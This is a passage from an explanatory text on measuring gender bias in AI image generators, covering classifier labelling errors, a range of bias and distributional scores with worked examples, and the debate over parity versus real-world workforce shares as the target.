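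A program's settings also matter. *Newer Is Not Fairer* ran DeepFace with an option that makes it return a label even when it finds no face. The study reports that all 8,100 images had detectable faces, but DeepFace's labels alone couldn't confirm this. One author checked DeepFace's labels on 50 images and agreed with 48 (96%, with a 95% interval of about 87% to 99%). Fifty images are too few to estimate accuracy for men and women separately. The study acknowledges the small sample and the lack of a second reviewer.

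### When a classifier declines more often for women

The rejection example above assumed that the classifier fails to label women as often as it fails to label men. A check by Chakraborty and colleagues shows that this assumption can be badly wrong. Their prompts specified a gender, so they knew which gender each image was supposed to show.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 examined 800 images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, half made with the standard method. It never labelled a requested woman as a man or a requested man as a woman. But with the standard method, it labelled 13% of the requested women as unclear and only 1% of the requested men. With 200 images of each gender, that would be about 26 women and 2 men.

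Gemini 3.5 Flash had the option "indeterminate" but recognised the requested gender in every standard image from this generator, including those of women whose gender Claude found unclear. Chakraborty and colleagues don't explain the difference. Claude may have required stronger evidence to classify someone as a woman, or the two models may have responded differently to the instructions.

If Claude behaved the same way with neutral prompts, it would label the images from a generator that drew 500 women and 500 men as 435 women, 495 men and 70 people of unclear gender. Leaving out the unclear images would put the share of women at 46.8% and the neutrality score at 0.305, below the true score of 0.333, so the generator would look slightly less neutral than it is. Including them would raise the score to 0.338, making the generator look slightly more neutral than it is.

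The researcher can correct this by dividing each count by the proportion of that group the classifier labels. Here, 435 / 0.87 and 495 / 0.99 both equal 500. As with labelling errors, the proportions have to come from similar images. With EAM, the debiasing method from the same study, Claude labelled 21% of the women and 0.5% of the men unclear. At those rates, the same balanced generator would appear to draw 44.3% women. A change that weakens the visual markers of gender could look like a fall in the number of women.

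A classifier forced to choose between "male" and "female" must still label images that show no clear gender. For a faceless firefighter, its answer may reflect only the gender it associates with firefighters. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* describes a useful way to test for this. The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Flash to generate faceless or obscured figures in 15 occupations, normally 60 images for each, and a human annotator removed any with visible signs of gender. They also asked the models a question without an image to see how each answered from the text alone. A researcher could run a classifier on the same images before using it in an audit. Any consistent preference for "male" or "female" would have to come from something other than visible gender.

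### Majority votes and hand-labelled samples

A common way to reduce labelling errors is to use several classifiers and take the majority answer. If three classifiers each label 90% of women correctly and their errors are independent, the majority will label 97.2% of women correctly. In practice, the classifiers are likely to mislabel the same pictures, such as those of women with short hair or bulky work clothes. If all three make exactly the same mistakes, voting has no benefit. All the classifiers that Lyu and colleagues tested were less accurate on women, so a vote among them would probably still undercount women.

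Models can agree on a wrong label, but disagreement is a good reason to look more closely. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* used three models built on different language models to make shared errors less likely. All three gave the same answer for about 73% of 3 million figures cropped from web pictures. For the remaining 27%, at least one model must have been wrong or have applied a different standard for what counts as unclear.

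Human votes have the same limits, but people can discuss difficult cases. Even the unanimous labels for partly hidden faces in *Beyond the Prompt* came from four people who worked on the same study and may share assumptions that other viewers don't.

Hand-labelling a random sample of the images is usually more useful than adding more classifiers. It lets the researcher measure the classifier's errors on the generator and prompts being studied, instead of relying on error rates from another study. The sample should include images with each label.

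For example, suppose a balanced generator produces 10,000 clear images and CLIP labels 5,365 of them male and 4,635 female. An annotator checks 400 images from each group. With the error rates from Lyu and colleagues, the annotator would find about 37 women among the "male" images and 11 men among the "female" ones. The estimated number of men is then

5,365 × 363/400 + 4,635 × 11/400 ≈ 4,996

This is almost exactly half. The margin of error is about 2 percentage points. It would be about 3.5 points if the annotator labelled 800 random images and the researcher ignored CLIP's labels. If the classifier can answer "N/A", the annotator should also check a sample of the images it labels "N/A" and record which ones show a person whose gender is easy to read.

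## Bias scores and distributional measures compared

After labeling every image, the researcher has to choose a formula, and the field has not settled on one. In the catalogue by Luna and colleagues, six procedures simply compare the proportions of women and men. Four use mean absolute deviation, two use the largest deviation from equal shares, and total variation, entropy and divergence appear once each. For a single prompt with two genders, most of these formulas are the same measurement on different scales. The choice matters when some images are unreadable, when the researcher averages over prompts, or when there are more than two groups.

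In the formulas below, m is the number of images labelled male, f is the number labelled female, and N is the total number of images, including unreadable ones.

### Differences between the counts

Average Gender divides the difference between the counts by the total:

Average Gender = (f − m) / N

The score runs from −1 (all men) to 1 (all women), and 0 means parity. Unreadable images stay in the denominator, so they move the score towards 0.

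The model bias score removes the sign and leaves out unreadable images:

model bias score = |m − f| / (m + f)

The score runs from 0 at parity to 1 when all the readable images show one gender. If no image is readable, the formula gives 0/0, so the score is undefined.

*How well can Text-to-Image Generative Models understand Ethical Natural Language Interventions?* (Bansal, Yin and colleagues, 2022) contains an early version of this score. Bansal, Yin and colleagues added phrases such as "if all individuals can be a doctor irrespective of their gender" to prompts and checked whether the images became more varied. For each occupation they calculated (m − f) / (m + f), which is positive when men are in the majority. Average Gender has the opposite sign, so a reader comparing two papers should check which convention each one uses.

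For a whole category of prompts, Bansal and colleagues added up the differences and the totals separately:

diversity score = Σ|m − f| / Σ(m + f)

A lower diversity score means more diverse images, despite the name. The score also gives more weight to prompts with more readable images. For example, if one prompt gives nine men and another gives one man, one woman and seven unreadable images, the diversity score is 9/11 = 0.82, while the simple average of the two bias scores is 0.5.

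That study left out images that annotators could not label with a single gender. With the added phrases, Stable Diffusion often produced such images because it drew several people in one picture. Bansal and colleagues therefore warn that the score alone was not a reliable guide to Stable Diffusion's output. In the hand-labelled results for police officers and doctors, the model's diversity score fell from 0.82 to 0.68 with the phrase about gender, and to 0.53 with the irrelevant phrase "if honesty is the best policy". Each prompt had only about nine images, so chance may explain much of both changes.

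For race and age, Sathe and colleagues extend Average Gender by calculating (a − b) / (a + b) for every pair of groups and averaging the results. Each denominator counts only the images in that pair, so unreadable images are excluded, which makes the extended version inconsistent with the original. For 50 men, no women and 50 unreadable images, Average Gender is −0.5, but the pairwise formula gives a difference of 1, the maximum.

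### Distances from a target

Distributional measures compare each group's share of the readable images with a target share. Let pᵢ be the observed share of group i, qᵢ its target share and k the number of groups. The target here is parity, so qᵢ = 1/k, but most of the formulas also work with other targets, such as workforce statistics.

Mean absolute deviation is the average gap between a group's share and its target:

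mean absolute deviation = (1/k) Σ|pᵢ − qᵢ|

For 75 men and 25 women, both gaps are 0.25, so their average is also 0.25. With two groups, the measure ranges from 0 to 0.5. The maximum falls as the number of groups rises, to 0.44 for three groups and 0.32 for five, so a lower value for race than for gender doesn't necessarily mean less bias.

Total variation distance is half the sum of the gaps:

total variation = ½ Σ|pᵢ − qᵢ|

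Total variation is the smallest share of the images that would have to change group to meet the target. For 75 men and 25 women, with parity as the target, it is 0.25, because 25 of the 100 images would have to show women instead of men. With two groups, total variation always equals mean absolute deviation. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, a study of how emotion words change the people in generated portraits, gives the range of total variation as 0 to 1. That is right for two arbitrary distributions, but when the target is parity among k groups, the maximum is 1 − 1/k, or 0.5 for two groups.

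Total variation has the same small-sample floor as the bias score, and the floor is higher when both distributions come from samples. If two generators each draw men half the time and make 32 images, the raw distance between them averages about 0.10, although the true distance is 0. *DefaultShift* (2026), which compares an image generator with a faster replacement, corrects for this floor. It repeatedly draws two random sets from the original generator's results, allowing repeats, and measures the total variation between them. It then subtracts the average of these measurements from the distance between the two generators and keeps any negative results. The correction removes most of the error, but *DefaultShift* cautions that it isn't exact, because the replacement's results may vary more or less than the original's.

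Euclidean distance squares the gaps before adding them:

Euclidean distance = √Σ(pᵢ − qᵢ)²

The Euclidean distance from a parity target runs from 0 to 0.71 for two groups. With several groups, the squaring gives one large gap more weight than several small ones. *KG-FairDiff* (2026), which presents a method for rewriting prompts to reduce bias, divides this distance by √k, where k is the number of groups, so the maximum for two groups is 0.5. It reports both the average distance across prompts and the distance calculated from the average shares, and proves that the second is never larger than the first, because opposite skews cancel when the shares are averaged. For the generator Zimage, the average gender distance across prompts was 0.32, and the distance calculated from the average shares was 0.04. These correspond to a typical split of 82 to 18 on each prompt, in either direction, and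 54 to 46 overall.

Kullback–Leibler divergence comes from information theory:

divergence = Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from parity for 75 images of men and 25 of women is 0.75 × log₂(1.5) + 0.25 × log₂(0.5) = 0.439 − 0.25 = 0.189 bits. A group that never appears contributes 0 to the sum. When the target is parity among k groups, the divergence ranges from 0 to log₂ k, which is 1 bit for two groups. It has no fixed upper limit for other targets, and it is infinite if the generator produces a group whose target share is zero.

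For this reason, *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) also reports Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two and stays between 0 and 1. The upper limit can mislead here too, because a generator that draws only men scores just 0.31 when the target is half men and half women.

The base of the logarithm also changes the number. *KG-FairDiff* uses natural logarithms, with which the same all-male generator scores 0.69 instead of 1.

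Entropy measures how spread out the images are over the groups. Normalised entropy divides it by its maximum:

normalised entropy = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ / log₂ k

Normalised entropy runs from 0, when all the readable images show one group, to 1 at parity. Divergence from parity equals log₂ k minus the entropy, where k is the number of groups, so the two measures contain the same information. For two groups, normalised entropy is 1 minus the divergence in bits. *When Cars Have Stereotypes* (2025) reverses the scale, using 1 minus normalised entropy to measure how concentrated the visual attributes of generated objects are.

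Entropy also converts into an "effective number" of groups, which is 2 raised to the power of the entropy in bits. A split of 75 to 25 has an effective number of 1.75, so it is as varied as 1.75 equally common genders. Zimage's pooled results had 1.99 effective genders out of 2 but only 2.82 effective races out of 7. The gender figure looks nearly perfect only because pooling hid large skews on individual prompts.

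### Testing for chance with chi-square

The chi-square statistic compares the observed counts with the counts expected under the target:

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

For two genders and a target of parity, the statistic simplifies to (m − f)² / (m + f), which excludes unreadable images. It ranges from 0 to the number of readable images, and a larger value means a generator at parity would be less likely to produce such an uneven result by chance.

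Chi-square measures evidence of a difference, which depends on the sample size as well as on the size of the difference.

| Men | Women | Share of men | χ² | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 75% | 1 | 0.32 |
| 15 | 5 | 75% | 5 | 0.025 |
| 75 | 25 | 75% | 25 | below 0.001 |
| 5,100 | 4,900 | 51% | 4 | 0.046 |

The top three rows show the same imbalance, but only two of them are statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The bottom row is significant even though the generator is only one percentage point from parity. Dividing χ² by the number of readable images and taking the square root gives the model bias score, which measures the size of the difference.

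The p-value for four images is a rough approximation. An exact binomial test is better for small samples, but its result also depends on the number of images. Contreras (2025), in *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, used this test on prompts about jobs. Amazon's Titan Image Generator v2 drew men in 12 of 16 images for male-dominated jobs, which is 25 percentage points from parity but not significant. FLUX1.1 [pro] drew men in 7 of 25 images for female-dominated jobs, a smaller gap of 22 points that was significant.

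### Four generators, nine measures

Suppose that four generators each make 100 images from the same prompt. The columns give the numbers of men, women and unreadable images.

| Measure | A: 50/50/0 | B: 75/25/0 | C: 50/0/50 | D: 0/0/100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average Gender | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Model bias score | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | undefined |
| Mean absolute deviation | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | undefined |
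| Total variation | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | undefined |
| Euclidean distance | 0 | 0.35 | 0.71 | undefined |
| Divergence (bits) | 0 | 0.19 | 1 | undefined |
| Normalised entropy | 1 | 0.81 | 0 | undefined |
| Chi-square | 0 | 25 | 50 | undefined |
| Neutrality | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.33 | 1 |

Higher is better for normalised entropy and Neutrality, and values closer to 0 are better for the rest.

Every measure that leaves out unreadable images ranks A first, B second and C last. B drew 25 women and C drew none, but Average Gender gives them the same score because in both cases men outnumber women by 50 and the denominator is 100.

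Neutrality gives A and C the same score because men make up half of all the images in both, and it ranks C above B. As with CoDi, whether C's score is justified depends on why its images are unreadable.

D gets a perfect score on Neutrality and Average Gender and no score on the other measures. Replacing the missing scores with 0 when averaging over prompts would give D a perfect model bias score and the worst possible normalised entropy. Skipping those prompts avoids this, but two generators' averages may then cover different prompts.

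Treating "unreadable" as a third group would give D a score, but the researcher would need to set a target share for that group. With a target of one third for each group, total variation is 0.33 for A and C, which tie again, 0.42 for B and 0.67 for D. If the target is for every image to be unreadable, D scores 0, C scores 0.5 and both A and B score 1. Leaving unreadable images out and reporting their share separately is easier to interpret, because it shows that all of C's readable images were of men and that half of its images were unreadable.

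### Why averages over prompts disagree

With two groups and no unreadable images, all the unsigned measures depend on the same quantity. Let d be the model bias score for one prompt. The shares of the two genders are then (1 + d)/2 and (1 − d)/2, and the other measures follow:

- Mean absolute deviation and total variation are both d/2.
- Euclidean distance is d/√2.
- Divergence is 1 minus the entropy of the two shares in bits, which rises with d.
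- Normalised entropy is 1 minus the divergence, so it falls as d rises.
- Neutrality is (1 − d)/(3 + d), which also falls as d rises.
- Chi-square is d² times the number of readable images.

If one generator has a larger d than another on a prompt, it looks worse on every measure except chi-square, which can reverse the order if the generators have different numbers of readable images.

Averages over several prompts can disagree, even when every image is readable. Suppose generator X draws 75% men and 25% women on every prompt, while generator Y draws equal numbers of men and women on half of the prompts and only men on the other half.

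| Average over prompts | X | Y | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model bias score | 0.5 | 0.5 | tie |
| Total variation | 0.25 | 0.25 | tie |
| Euclidean distance | 0.35 | 0.35 | tie |
| Divergence (bits) | 0.19 | 0.50 | X |
| Normalised entropy | 0.81 | 0.50 | X |
| Neutrality | 0.143 | 0.167 | Y |

The measures differ in how much they penalise each additional step away from parity. Total variation rises by 0.25 when the share of men goes from 50% to 75%, and by another 0.25 when it goes from 75% to 100%. Divergence rises by 0.19 over the first step and 0.81 over the second, so it penalises the prompts for which Y draws no women much more heavily. Neutrality falls by 0.19 over the first step and 0.14 over the second, so it penalises X's moderate skew on every prompt slightly more than Y's extreme skew on half of them.

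Pooling the counts would hide the difference completely, because both generators draw 75% men overall.

Whether X or Y is better depends on the use. If a teacher picks one of these prompts at random and requests ten pictures, the chance of getting no women is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%, with X and about 50% with Y. Divergence is the better guide if the concern is that women will be missing altogether. If the aim is to represent genders equally in as many occupations as possible, Y is better, because it is at parity on half of the prompts and X on none.

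### More than two groups

With three groups, the measures can give conflicting results even on a single prompt. The table compares two generators: one splits its images equally between two groups and omits the third, while the other produces mostly images of one group but includes all three.

| Measure | 50/50/0 | 70/15/15 | More balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest share | 50% | 70% | 50/50/0 |
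| Total variation | 0.33 | 0.37 | 50/50/0 |
| Euclidean distance | 0.41 | 0.45 | 50/50/0 |
| Neutrality, averaged over pairs | 0.111 | 0.102 | 50/50/0 |
| Bias score, averaged over pairs | 0.67 | 0.43 | 70/15/15 |
| Divergence (bits) | 0.58 | 0.40 | 70/15/15 |
| Normalised entropy | 0.63 | 0.75 | 70/15/15 |

A single dominant group strongly affects the largest share and total variation. Entropy and the pairwise bias score are more sensitive to a group that disappears. The pairwise score is 1, its maximum, for both pairs that include the missing group, however common the other two groups are.

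Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Generation without Unfair Distortions*, use a measure called the deviation ratio, which looks only at the group furthest from its equal share:

deviation ratio = maxᵢ |pᵢ − 1/k| / (1 − 1/k)

This measure runs from 0 at parity to 1 when one group takes every image, whatever the number of groups. With two groups it equals the model bias score. It gives 0.50 for the 50/50/0 generator and 0.55 for the 70/15/15 one. With four groups, the number that Park and colleagues use for race, a generator that omits two groups entirely can also look slightly more balanced than one that includes all four. A 50/50/0/0 split scores 0.33, and a 52/16/16/16 split scores 0.36.

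Their own debiasing method picks a gender or race at random for each image, with equal probability, and strengthens the features associated with it. On 36 occupations, it reduced Stable Diffusion 1.5's deviation ratio for gender from 0.71 to 0.06. With 160 images per occupation, a generator at exact parity would also average about 0.06 by chance, so the method left essentially no measurable gender bias.

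### Scores where higher is better

Some recent studies reverse the scale so that 1 is the best score. Contreras did this when testing 13 commercial generators in July 2025. An automated system wrote 75 prompts that described a person at work without stating a gender. The prompts covered 25 jobs stereotyped as male, 25 stereotyped as female and 25 with no strong stereotype. In United States labour figures, men's average share of workers was 81% in the first group, 17% in the second and 50% in the third.

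Each generator made one image per prompt, for a total of 965 images after ten refusals. An AI judge decided whether each image showed a man, and a human rater agreed with it on 135 of 140 sampled images. Men appeared in 93.0% of the images for male-stereotyped jobs, 22.5% for female-stereotyped jobs and 68.3% for jobs with no strong stereotype.

Contreras calculated two scores from the share of men in each set of jobs:

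Gender Bias Score = 1 − (|p_male − 0.5| + |p_female − 0.5|)

Fairness Score = 1 − ⅔ (|p_male − 0.5| + |p_female − 0.5| + |p_other − 0.5|)

The labels "male", "female" and "other" refer to job stereotypes. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and a higher Gender Bias Score means less bias. Since 2|p − 0.5| is the model bias score for two groups, each formula is 1 minus an average of bias scores over two or three sets of jobs. The table shows six of the 13 generators.

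| Generator | Men, male-stereotyped jobs | Men, female-stereotyped jobs | Men, other jobs | Men overall | Gender Bias Score | Fairness Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Canvas | 64% | 37.5% | 44% | 48.6% | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Titan v2 | 75% | 20% | 60% | 48.5% | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| Imagen 4 | 96% | 16% | 44% | 52.0% | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| FLUX1.1 [pro] | 100% | 28% | 80% | 69.3% | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Gen-4 | 96% | 4% | 40% | 46.7% | 0.08 | 0.32 |
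| Recraft V3 | 100% | 24% | 96% | 73.3% | 0.24 | 0.19 |

Amazon's Nova Canvas was the best of the 13 generators on both scores. A generator at exact parity would average only 0.84 on either score, because each set had about 25 images. Nova Canvas's results are therefore compatible with parity on these sets of jobs. Each job had only one image, so the results can't show whether Nova Canvas draws both women and men for each job.

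Runway's Gen-4 had the lowest Gender Bias Score, although its overall share of men was close to half. It drew men for nearly all the male-stereotyped jobs and women for nearly all the female-stereotyped ones. Recraft V3 had the lowest Fairness Score because it also drew men for 24 of the 25 other jobs, which the Gender Bias Score leaves out.

FLUX1.1 [pro] and Gen-4 have the same Fairness Score, which makes them a real case of the X and Y example. Averaged over the three sets of jobs, FLUX looks slightly better on divergence (0.47 bits against 0.51, where lower is better), while Gen-4 looks slightly better on Neutrality (0.097 against 0.091, where higher is better). These differences are far too small to matter with 25 images per set, but they show that the choice of formula can determine which of two tied models ranks higher.

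Both of Contreras's scores ignore the direction of a skew. A generator that followed every stereotype would get the same scores as one that reversed every stereotype, a Gender Bias Score of 0 and a Fairness Score of 0.33, if both drew equal numbers of women and men for the other jobs. A generator that drew only men for every job would get 0 on both scores. The judge's question asks only whether the picture shows a man, so people whose gender is unreadable are put in the same class as women. A generator that drew 50 men and 50 unreadable figures for each set would get a perfect 1, and one that drew only unreadable figures would get 0.

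Refusals can also affect the scores. Titan refused nine prompts, all for male-stereotyped jobs and mostly about people in authority. If it had generated images of men for all nine, its Gender Bias Score would have fallen from 0.45 to 0.36 and its Fairness Score from 0.57 to 0.51.

Fu, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *FairImagen*, use a score that works for any number of groups:

fairness = 1 − Σ|pᵢ − 1/k| / (2(1 − 1/k))

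The neutrality score is 1 minus the total variation distance from parity divided by its maximum. The score is therefore always 0 when only one group appears and 1 at parity. For two genders, it equals 1 minus the model bias score.

FairImagen is a debiasing method that edits the numbers a text encoder produces from the prompt to remove patterns that separate the groups. Fu and colleagues tested it on Stable Diffusion with 100 occupations and 12 images per prompt, and used DeepFace to label the people in the images.

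| Method | Gender fairness | Equivalent split |
|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 0.167 | 92 to 8 |
| Adding an instruction such as "Please avoid gender bias" | 0.292 | 85 to 15 |
| FairImagen | 0.560 | 72 to 28 |
| Hand-written prompts that name each gender equally often | 0.732 | 63 to 37 |

The hand-written prompts should have scored close to 1, since they asked for equal numbers of women and men. The shortfall could come from images that didn't follow the prompt, faces that DeepFace missed or mislabelled, or both. FairImagen's score of 0.56 may therefore also understate how evenly the method treats women and men.

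Gender and race scores both range from 0 to 1, but they aren't fully comparable. Fu and colleagues use five racial and ethnic groups, and 12 single-person images can't be divided equally among them. The closest split, 3/3/2/2/2, scores 0.875. A generator that picked each group with equal probability would average about 0.70 for race and 0.77 for gender.

*BiasIG* bases its score on the angle between the observed and target shares, treated as two arrows:

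score = ½ (cosine of the angle + 1)

No generator can score below 0.5. The formula converts cosines between −1 and 1 into scores between 0 and 1, but shares can't be negative, so the cosine can't be either. Against a target of half and half, a 75/25 split scores 0.95 and a generator that draws only men still scores 0.85. *BiasIG* reports overall scores of 82 to 89 out of 100 for eight generators. Those scores also cover race and age and use real-world targets, so they don't convert directly into a gender split, but a score in the eighties doesn't show that a generator is nearly free of bias.

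### Matching the measure to the question

Each measure is useful for a different purpose, and a study may need two or three. For every measure except Neutrality, the suggestions below assume the researcher leaves out unreadable images and reports their share separately.

| Question | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Which gender does the generator favour? | Average Gender, divided by the readable images only |
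| How uneven are women and men on a prompt? | Model bias score |
| How far is a typical group from its target share? | Mean absolute deviation |
| What share of the images would have to change to meet the target? | Total variation |
| Is one of several groups especially far from its target? | Euclidean distance, or the deviation ratio if the target is parity |
| How far are the images from a target, with extra weight on extreme skews? | Kullback–Leibler divergence |
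| How varied are the groups, and is one close to disappearing? | Normalised entropy or the effective number of groups |
| Could chance explain the imbalance? | Chi-square, or an exact test for small samples |
| How rarely does a model name its favourite group when "no preference" is the right answer? | Neutrality |

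## Equal numbers or real-world shares as the standard

To calculate a distance such as total variation, a researcher needs a reference distribution, meaning the shares of women and men that the generator ought to produce. Labour statistics show what share of receptionists are women, but not whether pictures of receptionists should match that share. Choosing the reference is partly a value judgement, so *Who Defines Fairness?* treats every target as normative. It declares a target first and then measures how far the images are from it.

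Researchers disagree about which target to use. In the catalogue by Luna and colleagues, five procedures compare the generated shares with equal shares, four with real-world proportions, and two with a target that can vary. Many of the others compare the numbers of women and men, which implicitly makes parity the target.

*Fair Diffusion* (2023) presents a debiasing method and tests it for occupational gender bias. The paper states that it assumes gender parity, but notes that the method can also aim for other shares.

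The standard can also depend on how people will use the images. The publisher of a careers booklet might want equal numbers of women and men in every job, while a newspaper illustrating an article about today's nursing workforce might want the real-world share. A hospital trying to recruit male nurses might want mostly men. The use also affects how much testing is appropriate. Luna and colleagues link their audits to the risk levels in the European Union's AI Act. They class police images as high-risk and recommend several kinds of test for them, while a simple count may be enough for classroom pictures.

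### One occupation, two standards

About 90% of receptionists in the United States are women, according to the 2023 labour statistics in *Newer Is Not Fairer*. The table shows four generators that each draw 100 receptionists, all with a readable gender.

| Women drawn | Gap from parity | Gap from the workforce share | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 40 points | 0 points | 0.05 |
| 70 | 20 points | 20 points | 0.18 |
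| 50 | 0 points | 40 points | 0.33 |
| 10 | 40 points | 80 points | 0.05 |

The generator that draws 90 women matches the workforce exactly, but it is 40 points from parity and has a bias score of 0.8 out of 1. More images or a better classifier wouldn't resolve the disagreement, because both results come from the same correct counts.

With 70 women, the generator draws too many for parity and too few to match the workforce. The direction of the bias depends on the standard whenever the generated share of women lies between 50% and their share of the workforce. Outside that range, the same gender is underrepresented by either standard.

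### The case for parity

A prompt such as "a photo of a receptionist" doesn't specify a gender, so it gives the generator no reason to prefer one. The obvious objection is that a receptionist picked at random is probably a woman. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Fact-or-Fair*, answer that group statistics shouldn't be overgeneralised to individuals. They want a model to be accurate when asked which group has the highest rate of something, but to represent groups evenly when asked for pictures of an unspecified person.

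Supporters of real-world shares can reply that a set of pictures showing 90 women and 10 men doesn't imply that any particular receptionist must be a woman. This is a good reply for large sets, but most users see only a few pictures. If a generator draws women 90% of the time, a user who requests four pictures has a 66% chance of seeing no men.

Research on how pictures affect beliefs also supports parity. In *Online images amplify gender bias*, participants searched online for descriptions of occupations and uploaded either pictures or text. Those who worked with pictures later reported stronger gender associations than those who worked with text and those in a control group. The average difference was only 0.06 on a scale from −1 (female) to 1 (male), but it was larger for some occupations. The average rating for "model" was −0.32 in the text group and −0.62 in the picture group.

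These results support the concern that skewed pictures strengthen stereotypes. They don't show that balanced pictures would weaken stereotypes, because the experiment compared pictures with text and used pictures from the web, not from an image generator.

Parity is also easier to apply, because many prompts have no suitable statistics. The tool in *Who Defines Fairness?* has a language model look up population figures, and uses equal shares when there are none, as with "a happy person". It also uses equal shares for "a person suspected of a crime", because the paper rejects arrest records as a target on the grounds that they partly reflect how the police work. So even someone who prefers real-world shares has to decide which statistics are suitable targets.

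For a prompt as general as "a person", the two standards are almost the same because women are about half of the population. Balestri found that Gemini drew only 1% men for that prompt, which is far from both standards. Pictures on the web are an unreliable substitute for population figures. According to *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, Google image results for "person" showed about 90% men in Hungary and Turkey but about 50% in Iceland and Finland.

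### The case for real-world shares

The main argument for real-world shares is accuracy. Women are about 4% of construction labourers in the United States. A set of pictures with equal numbers of women and men on building sites could give a false impression of the industry, and might suggest that women no longer face barriers to joining it. Defenders of parity can answer that each picture of a woman on a building site is still realistic, and that the set misleads only people who assume it reflects the actual share of women in the job. However, some readers of a news article or a textbook would make that assumption.

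Huang and colleagues prove that accuracy and evenness conflict, but they define accuracy narrowly. They count an answer as accurate if it names the group with the highest (or lowest) rate. With two groups, if a share *a* of a model's answers are accurate, the normalised entropy of its answers can't exceed that of a split of *a* to 1 − *a*. This limit is 1 when *a* = 0.5, about 0.47 when *a* = 0.9 and 0 when *a* = 1. By this definition, a generator that drew only women as receptionists would get the best accuracy score. Someone who wants pictures to match the workforce would still want 10% men, so the proof doesn't justify leaving men out.

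Real-world shares are hard to use as a standard because there is no single real-world share. Contreras collected both global and United States figures, and men's average share was about 3 percentage points higher globally for both the male-stereotyped and the female-stereotyped jobs. Contreras used four language models to look up these figures, and their estimates for the same job typically differed by 4 or 5 points, more than the gap between the global and United States averages.

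A job's real-world share of women can depend more on how the job is defined than on which country the data come from. "Cleaner" could mean a janitor (about 29% women in the United States) or a housekeeping cleaner (about 89%). *Newer Is Not Fairer* uses a weighted average of 46%, which describes neither job well. It also gives 74% for teachers, while Kamali and colleagues give 79.2%, using a later year and possibly a different category of teacher. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics doesn't publish percentages for occupations with fewer than 50,000 workers, so some jobs have no figure.

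Changing the standard can also reverse a ranking. Of the 13 generators that Contreras tested, Nova Canvas came closest to parity but had the largest combined gap from US workforce averages, missing them by 17 points for male-stereotyped jobs and 20 points for female-stereotyped jobs. Its exact rank is uncertain because each set had only about 25 images, but a generator near parity must be far from the workforce averages for jobs this segregated by gender.

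Contreras also calculates an amplification score, which compares how far the generated share and the workforce share each lie from 50%. Imagen 4 Fast scores 0.6% against US figures, close to a perfect match, even though it drew about 7 points too many men in both sets of jobs. The extra men made the male-stereotyped jobs more lopsided and the female-stereotyped jobs less so, and the two errors cancelled out in the average.

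### Results that miss both standards

*Newer Is Not Fairer*, published in September 2026, compares the gender split in images from four generations of Stable Diffusion with both an equal split and the US workforce. The researchers chose 20 occupations, ten historically dominated by men and ten by women. They wrote five prompts for each, such as "a photo of a nurse" and "a headshot of a nurse", and generated 20 images per prompt on each model. DeepFace then labelled the 8,000 images, 100 per occupation for each model, as showing men or women.

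Men appeared in 76.4% of the images. Women make up about 50% of the workforce on average across the 20 occupations, so their share of the images is roughly 27 points below both equal numbers and the real-world share. Even for the ten occupations dominated by women, men appeared in 57.6% of the images.

| Model | Men | Average distance from 50% men | Shortfall of women against the workforce, all jobs | Shortfall, female-dominated jobs |
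|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 77.0% | 28.9 points | 27.1 points | 41.1 points |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 77.3% | 31.5 points | 27.6 points | 39.8 points |
| SDXL | 81.0% | 32.5 points | 31.2 points | 45.9 points |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 70.1% | 29.1 points | 20.4 points | 26.0 points |

The paper gives the average shortfall as 20 to 46 points. The lower figure is for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium on all 20 occupations, and the higher is for SDXL on only the female-dominated ones. Across all occupations, the range is 20 to 31 points.

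The models didn't improve steadily. Versions 1.5 and 2.1 drew almost the same share of men, SDXL drew a larger share, and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium drew a smaller one. Whether the newest model is better than the oldest depends on the standard. The newest model's average shortfall against the workforce is about 7 points smaller, but its average distance from parity is slightly larger. It drew more women for jobs such as teaching and social work, which brought it closer to the workforce, but 98% of its pilots were men, up from 80–88% in the earlier models.

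For many occupations, the choice of standard makes no difference to the verdict.

| Occupation | Women in the US workforce | Women drawn | Compared with parity | Compared with the workforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer | 22% | 0–3% | too few | too few |
| Scientist | 48% | 1–18% | too few | too few |
| Cleaner | 46% | 8–20% | too few | too few |
| Hair stylist | 92% | 30–48% | too few | too few |
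| Nurse | 87% | 58–65% | too many | too few |
| Pilot (first three models) | 9% | 12–20% | too few | too many |
| Construction worker | 4% | 0–3% | too few | about right |

Women are 92% of real hair stylists but fewer than half of the generated ones, so there are too few by either standard. The same is true for scientists and cleaners even with much lower reference figures, since women are about 20% of physicists and 29% of janitors and the models drew smaller shares than that. The two standards give different results only for the last three rows. For example, the models are biased against women in nursing only if the workforce is the standard.

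The newest of these models dates from 2024, and the researchers' hardware couldn't run later versions. The researchers also tested GPT-image-1 on five of the occupations, with 20 images each. According to the published figures for each job, 70% of the people it drew were men, which is close to the workforce average for those jobs (about 67%) but 20 points from parity. It didn't match the workforce in every job, though, because it drew too few female nurses and too many female firefighters.

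Older generators also often failed to match the gender shares of the real workforce. According to Smith and colleagues, *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens* found that only 8 of 43 occupations came within 5% of US figures.

### Prompts that imply a group

Some prompts imply who should appear without naming a gender or race. A picture of eighteenth-century popes should show men, so neither equal numbers of men and women nor the gender shares of today's workforce is a sensible target.

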